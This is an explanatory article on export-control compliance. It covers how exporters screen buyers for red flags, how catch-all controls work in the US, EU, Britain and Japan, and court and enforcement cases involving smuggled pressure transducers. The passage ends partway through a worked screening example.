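# How exporters screen for suspicious buyers: red flags, catch-all controls and supplier tips

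## Why export enforcement depends on sellers

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of certain goods, software and technology to foreign buyers, chiefly to keep these items out of weapons programmes and away from governments and companies under sanctions. Officials write the rules and issue the permits, but a salesperson usually hears from a buyer well before any official learns of the deal. Enforcement therefore depends on sellers noticing buyers who may not be what they claim to be. In the United States, an exporter who finds a warning sign (a "red flag") must investigate it and either resolve it or stop the sale, but generally does not have to report the buyer to the government.

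### An order for ten pressure gauges

Mahmoud Yadegari was a Toronto truck driver whose company ran two trucks. In late 2008 he was trying to branch out into exporting, and a contact named Nima Tabari wanted pressure transducers, gauges that convert a pressure reading into an electrical signal. Yadegari tried suppliers in the United States and Europe and eventually bought ten transducers, at about $1,109 each, from the distributor for Setra Systems, a Massachusetts manufacturer. On March 4, 2009, he dropped off two of them at a DHL office, addressed to a trading company in Dubai. Cronk (2011), writing for the Ontario Court of Appeal in *R. v. Yadegari*, could reconstruct the deal in detail because the police had seized almost 300 pages of Yadegari's e-mails, but nobody who handled the order at the time could see nearly as much of it.

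The suppliers saw the most. They knew what the device does, who normally buys it and in what numbers, and they could ask questions before agreeing to anything. Several did ask, and repeatedly told Yadegari that they needed to know the final destination and that export restrictions applied. He told some suppliers that he was buying for a project in Iran and misled others about where the goods were going.

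DHL saw only a box and a waybill that described an electrical accessory worth $100. The Setra labels had been removed from the two gauges inside, which were marked only "Sample 1" and "Sample 2". Canadian exporters had to report in writing any goods worth more than $2,000, and the gauges were worth about $2,218 at the price Yadegari had paid.

A bank that handles the payment for such an order sees even less. It gets two company names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number, none of which shows whether a gauge is for a freeze-dryer or a uranium plant. The money also may not follow the goods. *Export Control Laws* (Fayhee, Dunlap and colleagues, 2013), a Justice Department bulletin for prosecutors, gives the example of a Dutch trading company that orders American goods and has them shipped to Malaysia and then on to Iran, while the payment takes an entirely different route. Banks have to block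 payments to parties that the United Nations has sanctioned over weapons programmes, but FATF (2025), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against illicit finance, judged that only 16% of the countries it had assessed were doing this reasonably well.

The government sees what people file with it and what its intelligence agencies pick up. Yadegari applied for no licence, and his shipping papers were false. According to *A Smuggler's Procurement of Nuclear Dual-Use Pressure Transducers for Iran* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009), Setra had become suspicious of the sale and told US officials, who alerted Canada, and the Canadian authorities stopped the parcel. This account relies on press reports from before the trial. Even with the e-mails in evidence, the prosecution conceded on appeal that it had shown no link between the gauges and Iran's enrichment programme. If prosecutors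 with a seized computer could not establish what the gauges were for, a sales office had little chance of doing so, but a sales office can notice when a customer's answers do not make sense.

### The basic terms

Pressure transducers are gauges that count as dual-use goods, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. Factories use them in medical sterilisation and food drying, and enrichment plants use them to monitor the gas in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

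A control list gives the technical specifications of items that may need government permission to leave the country. The American list for dual-use goods, the Commerce Control List, is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The list has ten categories, and each entry has a code, which for these transducers is 2B230. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labeled EAR99, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

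An exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS can refer the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The whole process, including any dispute between agencies, should finish within 90 days.

Officials reviewing an application want to know the end user (the party that will finally use the item) and the end use (the purpose it will serve). Diversion happens when the item ends up with a different user, use or destination from the one the exporter declared or the government permitted. It usually involves an intermediary between the seller and the end user, such as a trader, an agent or a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport). Many intermediaries are honest, and Setra itself sold through one. A front company is an intermediary that buys in its own name to hide the real end user.

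Chitron Electronics, of Waltham, Massachusetts, was a front company of this kind for about a decade. According to Fayhee and colleagues, its owner told the staff not to let American suppliers know that the parts were going overseas. The suppliers delivered to Waltham, where Chitron's employees repacked the parts and sent them through Hong Kong to the parent company in Shenzhen, whose major customer was the Chinese military. As far as the suppliers could tell, they had made a domestic sale, and they had no obvious reason to think about export law.

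### Why lists fall short

The international specification that Canada applied to Yadegari's gauges has three requirements. The gauge must be able to measure absolute pressure somewhere between 0 and 13 kilopascals (kPa), where 13 kPa is roughly an eighth of normal air pressure. Its pressure-sensing elements must be made of, or protected by, aluminium, nickel or certain alloys, and a nickel alloy counts only if it is more than 60% nickel by weight. The gauge must also be accurate to better than 1% of full scale if its maximum reading is below 13 kPa, or to better than 130 pascals if its maximum is higher.

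These numbers have good engineering reasons, since the gas in a centrifuge has to stay below 13 kPa and nickel resists corrosion. But Yadegari's gauges came close to falling outside the controls. The diaphragm, the part that flexes under pressure, was only 50 to 55% nickel, while the tube and housing welded to it were about 72%. His lawyers argued that the sensing unit as a whole had to pass 60%. The prosecution would have failed on that reading, because nobody at trial had evidence of how much each part weighed. Cronk rejected the argument, partly because it would have exempted a gauge with a pure nickel diaphragm and a plastic housing, which might still work for enrichment. The court learned what the parts were made of from an engineering manager at Setra.

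Manufacturers also sell unlisted products that are similar to listed ones. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, which teaches staff to recognise controlled equipment, includes two absolute-pressure gauges from MKS Instruments. The 626D, which costs $1,260 and is accurate to 0.25% of the reading, is on the list, but the 750C, which costs $1,092 and is accurate to 1%, is not. Brooks Instrument's *Compliance & Trade Information* gives the company's BVT200 vacuum gauges the control code 2B230 and classes its BVT100 gauges as EAR99, which means they are unlisted. A buyer who can accept a slightly worse instrument may therefore be able to avoid the list, though these examples don't show that the unlisted models would work in a centrifuge plant. Governments have responded with catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what.

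Governments also publish lists of people and companies that sellers should not supply, or should supply only with a licence. These lists have a simpler weakness, because buyers can switch to a new company name for very little money. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) describes a US case over parts for Iranian missiles and drones in which the defendants used several Chinese front companies interchangeably from 2007 until at least 2020. Albright and colleagues report that Canadian authorities seized more than two dozen nuclear-related items in about a year but prosecuted no one, because the exporters named on the paperwork were fictitious.

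Some smugglers order under the names of legitimate companies. Sihai Cheng, a middleman in Shanghai, pleaded guilty to exporting MKS transducers to Iran; ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* puts the number at more than 1,000. Ian Stewart, who headed a King's College London project on illicit trade, describes the scheme in The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016). The conspirators sent MKS false end-user statements, some in the names of real MKS customers, so checking those names against a list of banned parties would have turned up nothing.

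### What sellers know and what they miss

Stewart notes that fewer than ten firms in the world make these transducers. An enrichment programme that cannot make its own must get them from one of those firms, directly or indirectly, so the firms' order books are an obvious place to look for signs of such a programme. The firms also know what a normal order looks like. Lukas Winkler, chief executive of the Swiss maker Inficon, told the Associated Press that an order for one gauge is nothing special, while an order for 100 is very unusual.

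In January 2009, a Chinese company called Roc-Master ordered 108 gauges from Heli-Ocean, Inficon's agent in Taiwan, for delivery to Shanghai, according to a news agency report in the Taipei Times (2010). Inficon received a certificate that named a Chinese end user, but the quantity still concerned the company, and it reported the transaction to the Swiss authorities before the goods left. The gauges later reached Iran. The authorities said afterwards that the sale had needed no licence because Inficon did not know the gauges were going there.

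Heli-Ocean did know the gauges were going to Iran. Roc-Master had sent it a second purchase order, backdated to match the first, with Tehran airport as the delivery address and a price almost $33,500 higher. Heli-Ocean was worried enough that Roc-Master e-mailed it an assurance that the gauges were not for Iran's nuclear industry, but it told neither Inficon nor the authorities. A Taiwanese official said afterwards that the gauges were not sensitive enough for Taiwan's control list, but three experts who examined the specifications for the agency disagreed.

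Inficon was suspicious, and its own agent knew the fact that would have confirmed the suspicion. Winkler said he would never have sold the gauges if he had known who the real customer was, and Swiss officials said they would never have licensed the export.

Smugglers' enquiries are also harder to notice than they seem in hindsight. According to an estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security, smuggling networks account for less than a tenth of one percent of the enquiries that one manufacturer of dual-use goods receives. The exact figure should not carry much weight, since it reflects only one company's experience. But if it is about right, and the sales team treats one enquiry in ten as suspicious, more than 99 in 100 of the enquiries it suspects will come from innocent customers, even if it catches every smuggler.

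### Who licenses, investigates and prosecutes

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports, the State Department licenses arms, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear facilities and material. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement investigates alongside Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, and the Justice Department prosecutes. All of them took part in the Cheng case, according to *Indicted Chinese National Lands At Boston's Logan Airport To Face Federal Prosecution* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. BIS can also impose its own penalties, such as barring a person from US exports, as its *Order Denying Export Privileges* did to Cheng after his conviction. The European Union has a common dual-use regulation, but its member states handle licensing and enforcement.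 In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control issues licences, customs investigators pursue violations, and public prosecutors bring the cases. Britain divides the work between the Export Control Joint Unit, HM Revenue and Customs, and the Crown Prosecution Service. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues licences, and the police and public prosecutors handle criminal cases.

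### Four things a seller can do

A seller with doubts about an order can question the buyer, refuse the sale, apply for a licence or report the buyer to the authorities. The seller can do any one of these without doing the others.

A US exporter that encounters a red flag has to start by asking questions, which takes little effort, but the buyer supplies the answers. On the day Yadegari took his parcel to DHL, a German supplier asked him to sign an assurance about how he would use its goods. He completed it the next day, promising not to send the goods to Iran.

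A seller that refuses an order keeps its own goods out of the deal, but the buyer can go elsewhere. In February 2009, a valve supplier refused to quote Yadegari a price because the valves were for an embargoed country, and within weeks he took the gauges to the DHL counter. According to The Diplomat, staff at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary told Cheng that they could not sell to him directly, and someone then advised him that he could get the gauges through another Chinese businessman.

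Applying for a licence leaves the decision to officials, who may know things about the buyer that the seller does not. But officials also depend on the application being true. The US government licensed the MKS gauges for export to China, and Qiang Hu, a manager at the Shanghai subsidiary, admitted submitting false information to obtain and use the licences (King's College London, 2014). Stewart says he is guessing, but he thinks intelligence agencies probably exposed Cheng's network, rather than anything in the licensing process. If he is right, sellers are not the government's only source of information.

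A supplier tip, in which a company reports a suspicious buyer, is different from a voluntary disclosure, in which a company admits its own violation. Reporting an order is also separate from refusing it. Setra's tip helped the Canadian authorities stop a parcel, whereas Inficon reported its order and then shipped it. An American maker of dual-use goods that turns a suspicious buyer away and tells nobody has generally broken no rule. Arms exporters face stricter rules and must inform the State Department of exports of defence articles to embargoed countries. But Fayhee and colleagues report that this duty had existed for 25 years before prosecutors first charged anyone with neglecting it, in a 2012 case against subsidiaries of United Technologies over software for a Chinese attack helicopter.

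## Catch-all controls and what triggers them

A weapons programme can use many kinds of ordinary goods, so a catch-all control has to specify when the sale of an unlisted product needs a licence. The exporter usually needs one after learning something about the customer, or after the government tells the exporter there is a problem.

### How the controls began

The United States has had a catch-all rule for nuclear uses since the early 1980s, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a Commerce Department export policy analyst. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, American officials discovered that Iraq had also used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, none of which the nuclear rule covered.

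This discovery came just as the Cold War was ending and the government was removing goods from its control list. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. The administration of George H. W. Bush responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the catch-all approach to chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. By Nilsson's count, more than 95% of American exports were unlisted goods, so the initiative let the government restrict almost any sale while leaving most trade alone.

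Other countries followed, and the Commerce Department's *Missile Technology* (2001) dates the European Union's catch-all controls to 1995, Japan's to 1996 and Russia's to 1999. Britain, then an EU member, applied the EU rule. Some national rules came earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress, already described German and Japanese rules for unlisted goods that depended on the exporter's knowledge.

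### When the exporter knows

Suppose a trading company in Malaysia orders 20 unlisted vacuum gauges, similar to the EAR99 models that Brooks Instrument sells. Before the gauges ship, the buyer's engineer mentions in an e-mail that they are for a uranium enrichment plant.

If the seller is American, it now needs a licence. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* requires one when the exporter knows, at the time of export, that an item will go directly or indirectly into certain nuclear activities. These include any work on nuclear explosives, and work on reactors and some other facilities that are not under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. They also include enrichment and reprocessing plants that are under safeguards. The engineer's e-mail therefore triggers the rule even if the plant is peaceful and inspectors visit it regularly. The rule exempts exports to a short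 list of countries that does not include Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy End User and End Use Based* has parallel prohibitions for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons.

The American seller can apply for the licence or drop the order. If it applies, officials consider whether the gauges suit the stated use, whether that use makes sense for this customer, and whether the customer has a history of clandestine buying. They also look at the importing country's treaty commitments and at intelligence about its nuclear intentions. If the seller drops the order, this rule does not require it to tell anyone. The rule only forbids firms to export without a licence, although the Office of Technology Assessment described its knowledge test as making them pass suspicious information to the government.

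An EU seller has a different duty. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, an exporter who is aware that unlisted dual-use items are intended for certain uses must notify the national authority. The authority then decides whether the export needs an authorisation, the EU's term for a licence. The uses in question are

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles that can deliver them;
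- military end uses in countries under an arms embargo; and
- parts for military goods that someone has already exported illegally from the EU.

If a German company received the engineer's e-mail and knew that the enrichment plant was part of a weapons programme, it would have to notify the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. The American company's duty applies to any enrichment plant, while Article 4 refers to nuclear weapons. But only the German company has to report what it knows to the government.

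The EU duty is also limited because Article 4 applies to items that the exporter "proposes to export". A company that cancels the order immediately after reading the e-mail could argue that it no longer proposes to export anything and so has nothing to notify. The regulation is therefore more likely to produce reports about sales that companies still want to make than about buyers they have already turned away.

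### When the government tells the exporter

Now suppose the engineer never sends the e-mail. The Malaysian company looks like any other customer, but an intelligence agency has linked it to a weapons programme.

In the United States, BIS can tell the seller that it needs a licence for one specific export, or for all exports of certain items to a certain end user. The legal test is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will go to one of the prohibited nuclear activities, so BIS does not have to show that they will. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give a specific notice. A phone call is enough to begin with, but a signed letter must follow within two working days.

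This is the legal basis of the "is informed" letter, which applies whatever the seller believes about the end use. Even if the American company is sure that the gauges are for drying fruit, it cannot ship them without a licence. An exporter who knows about a prohibited use must apply for a licence even if BIS has sent no letter.

The EU rule works in much the same way. If the national authority informs the German company that the gauges "are or may be intended" for one of the uses in Article 4, the company immediately needs an authorisation. A company that finds out for itself has to notify the authority and wait for it to decide whether an authorisation is required.

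Nilsson says that American exporters asked for the notices because they did not know which customers worried the government. But a notice to one company does not bind its competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment heard from firms that had lost business after a notice while others, who had received no warning, kept selling to the same customer. Commerce officials admitted that they had sometimes informed firms selectively and promised to do better. BIS can put every exporter on notice by naming the customer in a published regulation, but this also alerts the customer.

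### When the exporter only suspects

In practice a seller is more likely to have neither an e-mail nor a letter. Perhaps the Malaysian company says it processes food but cannot explain why it needs to measure such low pressures.

American law has no separate trigger for suspicion, but it defines knowledge broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability. In a footnote to its nuclear rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the term includes "reason to know". The buyer's weak answer is a red flag, and if the seller ships the gauges without resolving it, the government may later argue that the seller had the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

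Under official guidance from 1993, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, exporters had no duty to verify a customer's statements if there were no red flags.

In the EU, whether suspicion alone can trigger an authorisation requirement depends on the country. Article 4 allows each member state to require an authorisation when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the listed uses. Where a state has not adopted such a law, Article 4 does not oblige the German company, or any other, to notify anyone until it is aware of a listed use. A company that only suspects such a use can still ask the authority for advice, and a cautious one probably would.

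### Military and intelligence customers

The catch-all rules for military customers are more selective, presumably because armies buy many things that have little to do with weapons. For Belarus and Russia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is for a military end use or a military end user. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement applies only to items on a special list.

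The gauges are EAR99 goods, which are not on the special list, so an American company that knew they were going to a Chinese arms factory would not need a licence under this rule. It would need one if the factory were Russian. But BIS can send a notice about any item for any of the seven countries, so it could stop the Chinese sale if it heard about it.

"Military end user" here covers the armed forces, the national police and any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses, such as making or repairing weapons. BIS names some military end users, but warns that its lists are incomplete for buyers located in the countries themselves. An exporter selling special-list items to a Chinese machine shop therefore has to work out for itself whether the shop supplies the army. A licence application is unlikely to succeed. Officials start from a presumption of denial for the larger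 group of countries and a policy of denial for Russia and Belarus, with an exception for EAR99 food and medicine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on military-intelligence customers in 2021. These apply to any item under the EAR, so they would cover the gauges if the Chinese buyer were a military intelligence agency. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* also restricts what American citizens and companies can do to support such agencies, even when the goods are outside the EAR.

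Article 4 of the EU regulation is narrower. It covers military end uses only in countries under an arms embargo. An end use is military if the goods become part of a military item, or if a factory uses them to develop, produce or maintain one. So selling gauges to an army's food-processing plant would not count, even in an embargoed country.

### When a listed company owns the buyer

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. Until September 2025, a listed company could avoid these restrictions by setting up a legally separate subsidiary, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS then published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies.

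BIS adds together the stakes of different listed parties. In one of its examples, Company A owns 35% of Company C, and Company B owns 15%. A and B are both on the Entity List, so their combined stake of 50% just reaches the threshold. Exporters need a licence to sell A any item under the EAR, but they need one for B only if the item is on the control list. The stricter requirement applies to C. An American company could therefore sell its unlisted gauges to B without a licence but would need one to sell them to C. This would be true even if A owned 15% and B owned 35%.

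Company C also owns half of Company D. The rule treats C as a restricted company in its own right and counts its whole stake, so exporters would need a licence to sell the gauges to D as well, even though multiplying the percentages gives A and B only a 25% interest in D between them.

Unlike the catch-all rules for weapons programmes, the Affiliates Rule applies regardless of what the exporter knows. An exporter who ships to C without the necessary licence breaks the law even if it did not know who owned C, although its ignorance may reduce the penalty. BIS said exporters have an affirmative duty to determine who owns the other parties to a transaction. The 1993 guidance, by contrast, let exporters take a customer's word when nothing looked wrong.

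The rule also added Red Flag 29 to the official guidance on warning signs. This red flag applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of the buyer. The exporter must then find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it needs the same licence it would need to sell to the listed owner, unless an exception applies. A stake clearly below 50% does not automatically trigger the licence requirement, but BIS regards a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

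BIS expected this to produce only 245 more licence applications a year. Exporters would do most of their work checking the ownership of customers who turn out to be unrestricted, which would be difficult in countries where company ownership is not public. BIS argued that exporters should already be making similar checks, because the Treasury has long applied a 50% rule to companies owned by people and firms under its blocking sanctions.

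The Affiliates Rule had been in effect for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. The National Law Review attributes the original suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended export controls on rare earth minerals, and notes that the new date matches the truce's extension. The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again, and that decision may depend more on the trade talks than on how well the rule works.

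Under the official text, the suspension covers Red Flag 29. The Affiliates Rule created this red flag by amending part 732 of the EAR, and both suspension notices cover the amendments to part 732. In the first notice, BIS also says it is suspending "all changes" the rule made to the EAR. Exporters have nonetheless received conflicting advice. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, claims that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension.

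The firm is right that record-keeping duties continue, because they come from part 762, which the suspension does not affect. The older guidance on red flags remains in force. An exporter who learns that a listed company owns part of its customer still has good reason to ask whether the goods will end up with the owner. But until the suspension ends, the exporter has no specific duty to establish the percentage or get a licence.

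### Are the tests too vague?

Exporters have complained about the knowledge tests since the early 1990s. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, their main argument was that a company cannot be confident about what it "knows" without an expensive programme to investigate its customers, which in effect means doing intelligence work for the government.

They also thought that the tests punished careful companies. Such a company asks questions, finds a problem, applies for a licence and perhaps loses the sale. A criminal firm doesn't apply. Neither does an honest firm that has never heard of the rule, and it may pick up the order that the careful company lost. If foreign suppliers also sell the product freely, the weapons programme still gets it.

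The National Association of Manufacturers proposed replacing the tests with a single published list of every product, country and end user that required a licence. Such a list would be easier to follow, but smugglers could use it to see which of their front companies they need to replace. It could also expose intelligence sources, or damage an innocent company if the information is wrong.

Defenders of knowledge tests were mainly worried about suppliers who ignore their suspicions about an order. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of a military research establishment that orders parts suitable for calutrons, the magnet-based uranium enrichment machines that Iraq had built. The supplier might well realise what the parts were for, but if none were on a control list and the law had no knowledge test, it could legally sell them.

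The defenders also argued that the vagueness did little harm in practice. Courts had not generally accepted unreasonable interpretations of "reason to know", and as of 1994 no company appeared to have been penalised for failing to apply for a licence under these tests. The lack of penalties should have reassured careful exporters, but it also supports their complaint, because careless competitors had not been penalised either. The Commerce Department conceded in *Missile Technology* that cases under the "knowing" standard were difficult to detect, investigate and prosecute.

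One alternative was to require a licence only when the government had informed the exporter. Germany, which had a stricter rule of its own, seemed willing to accept this in negotiations over the EU's first regulation. Exporters would have known exactly when they needed a licence, but the government would have had to discover every suspicious order itself, including those only the seller had seen. The EU eventually kept a duty for exporters who are aware of a prohibited use, but reduced it to notifying the authority. This seems a reasonable compromise because officials make the hardest judgement, though a company still has to decide when a suspicion has become awareness.

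### How many licences and denials

Official figures rarely separate catch-all cases from the rest. The Commerce Department received 942 applications to export missile-related goods in fiscal year 2000, worth $815 million. It approved 717, denied 46 and returned 139 without a decision, and 40 were still pending at the end of the year.

About a third of the year's applications were for EAR99 goods, which normally need a licence only because of the customer, the use or the destination. But the department had just relaxed its policy on selling such goods to listed organisations in India and Pakistan, which had helped double the number of applications. The figures therefore don't show how often a company applied because of something it had found out itself.

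The number of denials does not show how many sales the controls prevented. According to *Missile Technology*, exporters generally gave up on a sale if informal discussions suggested that officials would reject it. The statistics also omit orders that a company cancels after reading a worrying e-mail.

### Britain and Japan

Britain kept the EU's approach after leaving the Union, and the EU regulation itself still applies in Northern Ireland. An exporter in Great Britain that is aware of a prohibited use must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The Export Control Order 2008 also requires a licence if the exporter has grounds for suspecting that goods are for weapons of mass destruction, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that they are not.

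In 2022 Britain added China to the destinations covered by its military end-use control. It also gave itself the power to stop unlisted goods going to the armed forces, police or security services of those destinations. To limit the burden on ordinary trade, this wider control applies only when the government informs the exporter.

Japan's rules depend less on what the exporter believes than on what its records show. For weapons of mass destruction, the exporter has to check the contract, other documents and what the buyer has told it. If these indicate that the item will be used for such weapons, or that the user is involved in them, the exporter generally needs a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI publishes a list of foreign users of concern to help exporters check. It can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence.

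A revision that took effect in October 2025 extended these checks to conventional weapons. Exporters sending certain higher-risk unlisted goods to most destinations now have to check the use and the user themselves. Previously, they generally needed a licence only if METI told them so. METI can also now send notices about exports to trusted countries, which had been exempt from the catch-all rules, if it fears that a buyer is routing goods through one of them to get around the controls.

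| | United States | European Union | Great Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter knows of a weapons-of-mass-destruction use | Needs a licence to proceed | Must notify the authority, which decides | Must notify the government, which decides | Needs a licence if the documents or the buyer's statements show it |
| Government informs the exporter | Needs a licence | Needs an authorisation | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
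| Exporter only suspects | Must resolve red flags; strong suspicion can count as knowledge | Depends on national law | Needs a licence unless reasonable enquiries settle the doubt | Must check the use and the user |
| Military uses of unlisted goods | Any item for Russia and Belarus; special-list items for five other countries; any item after a notice | Certain uses in countries under an arms embargo | Embargoed countries and China; wider control after a notice | Checks on higher-risk goods for most destinations; other goods mainly after a notice |

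## How an exporter screens an order

American catch-all rules depend on what an exporter knows, so exporters need a way to decide how thoroughly to check an order. BIS sets out the official method in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR with six steps of "Know Your Customer" guidance and 29 examples of red flags.

Under the guidance, which keeps a rule from 1993, an exporter has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says unless there are red flags or another part of the EAR expressly requires it. The exporter can also repeat the customer's account of the end use in the documents it files with the government. Screening is therefore less likely to catch a buyer who gives a plausible account. A routine order under a familiar name, like some of those from Sihai Cheng's group, gives the seller little reason to investigate.

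*Know Your Customer Resources*, a BIS training presentation by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, suggests asking three questions about any order. Is the customer on a government list? Does the transaction make sense? Are there any red flags?

### Checking names against lists

The Consolidated Screening List combines the lists of restricted parties that the Commerce, State and Treasury departments keep, and the government updates it daily. An exporter can first check the buyer, the end user and any intermediaries against it.

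A match does not always rule out a sale. BIS explained some of the differences between lists in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposal it later withdrew. A denial order bars the sales it covers, whereas an Entity List match may only require the exporter to apply for a licence. The Unverified List named parties to earlier transactions that American officials could not check with a visit, for reasons outside the government's control, and BIS treated a name on that list as a red flag.

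The same customer's name may also appear in several forms. BIS proposed that an exporter who finds a similar but not identical name should take reasonable steps to find out whether it belongs to the same party. In a letter in BIS's *Record of Comments* on the proposal, Sun Microsystems, a computer manufacturer, wrote that names vary because of typing errors, different subsidiaries and different ways of writing Chinese, Arabic or Cyrillic names in Latin letters. An employee can check a few of these variations by hand, but a large company's order system handles thousands of transactions. Software that accepts only exact matches will miss some listed companies, and looser matching will delay more innocent customers' orders. According to ST&R, a trade law firm, BIS has warned exporters that automated screening may not be enough and that someone may need to review the results.

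Addresses are useful because a company can change its name without moving. BIS advises exporters to research a new customer more thoroughly if its address resembles a listed party's or is close to end users of concern. But the National Council on International Trade Development, a trade association, pointed out in its comments that post office boxes are the usual way to receive mail in many Middle Eastern countries. An exporter may not learn much from a box number about where the customer works.

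Ownership is harder to check, because a listed company's subsidiary may not appear on any list under its own name. USCBC, a trade group for American companies doing business in China, complained in its *Affiliates Rule Comment November 13* (2025) that information about owners is often incomplete or unobtainable. The suspended Red Flag 29 depends on the same information.

Even a perfect search will miss a front company that opened last month or an end user the buyer never mentions. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, also worried that, in online sales, software could check names and countries but not take account of a rumour that an employee in a distant office had heard.

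### What the red flags test

BIS presents its red flags as examples, so an exporter cannot dismiss an odd fact just because it isn't on the list. Several of the newer flags concern advanced chips and cloud computing. The general ones mostly concern the product, the buyer's answers, the payment, the delivery or the buyer's history.

Some orders do not fit the buyer. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that wants several sophisticated lasers. An order may also not fit the country, as when a buyer orders chip-making equipment for a place with no electronics industry, or 120-volt equipment for one with a 220-volt supply. A separate flag covers parts for certain military and space equipment. If a buyer orders enough parts to service a hundred machines and the exporter knows the country has only two, the exporter should ask where the extra parts are going.

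Other flags concern how open the buyer is. A buyer may be reluctant to say what a product is for, or evasive about whether the product will stay in the country. The buyer may also decline routine installation, training or maintenance, presumably because a visiting technician would see where the equipment was and how it was being used. But exporters can easily misread a customer's answers. Lawyers for Computer Associates, a software company, told BIS that a buyer might be unclear simply because of a language barrier.

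A buyer's offer to pay cash for a very expensive item is suspicious if the terms of sale would normally call for financing. Kawasaki and colleagues say freight forwarders should also be wary if the company paying is in a different country from the goods' destination and has no apparent connection to the sale.

The delivery flags include vague dates, remote destinations, unusual routes and packaging that does not suit the stated shipping method. A freight forwarder's address as the final destination is a bad sign, because forwarders move goods and don't normally use them. ST&R also flags new customers who buy "ex works" (taking over the goods at the seller's premises) and leave all the shipping to a forwarder. This is legal, but the seller may never learn the route.

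A customer with little or no business background is another red flag, and BIS advises caution about companies with no website or entry in online business directories. Some of the most useful historical clues are in the seller's own files. If a new customer orders a part that the seller originally designed for a company now on the Entity List, the seller has good reason to suspect that the customer has taken over the listed company's work, even if no public record connects them. BIS has a similar flag for a new customer that shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company.

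### Why service requests matter

When a seller first decides whether to supply a buyer, it may know little beyond what the buyer has told it. If the buyer later asks for a repair or upgrade, the seller has another chance to check those statements. The buyer may have to provide a serial number, describe a fault or let a technician into the building, and the seller can compare what it learns with what the buyer said at the time of the sale.

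BIS has two red flags for requests to service equipment. One applies when the seller is unsure whether the equipment had the licence it needed. For example, if a company asks for service on a machine that officials would almost certainly have refused to license for it, the seller should ask how the company got it. The other applies when somebody has altered the equipment after export for a more advanced use that would normally require a licence.

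The seller has to resolve the problem before servicing the machine, because servicing it with knowledge of an export violation can itself be a violation. Refusing service may make the machine harder to keep running, though it will not bring the machine back.

This second look is most useful for complex equipment that only the manufacturer can maintain. A buyer whose vacuum gauge breaks will probably just order another one. Manufacturers may also have no record of who owns their equipment. In its comments on a proposed red flag for spare parts, the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer noted that independent distributors do not always give manufacturers their customers' names, and that legitimate buyers often fail to return warranty cards.

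### One order in six steps

Suppose the buyer in the Malaysian order for 20 unlisted vacuum gauges is instead a food company, which tells the American manufacturer that the gauges are for its freeze-dryers. The price includes a technician's visit to install them. The company is a new customer, and the manufacturer finds no match for it on the government's lists.

The first step is to look for red flags, and the manufacturer finds two within a week. The buyer changes the delivery address from its factory to a warehouse across town. It also says it does not want the technician to come.

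The manufacturer now has a duty to inquire. In its 2004 proposal, BIS said an exporter should inquire as thoroughly as is reasonable for a business in its position, so a manufacturer selling custom equipment to an industry it knows well might have to inquire more closely than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. An exporter could question the customer, search public information and, where appropriate, consult official sources.

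In this case the buyer explains that a fire has damaged the factory's storeroom, and the manufacturer finds a local news report about the fire. The buyer also says that its own engineers will install the gauges. The manufacturer asks about the dryers and learns that the factory has two, each using two gauges. The buyer says that the other 16 gauges are spares.

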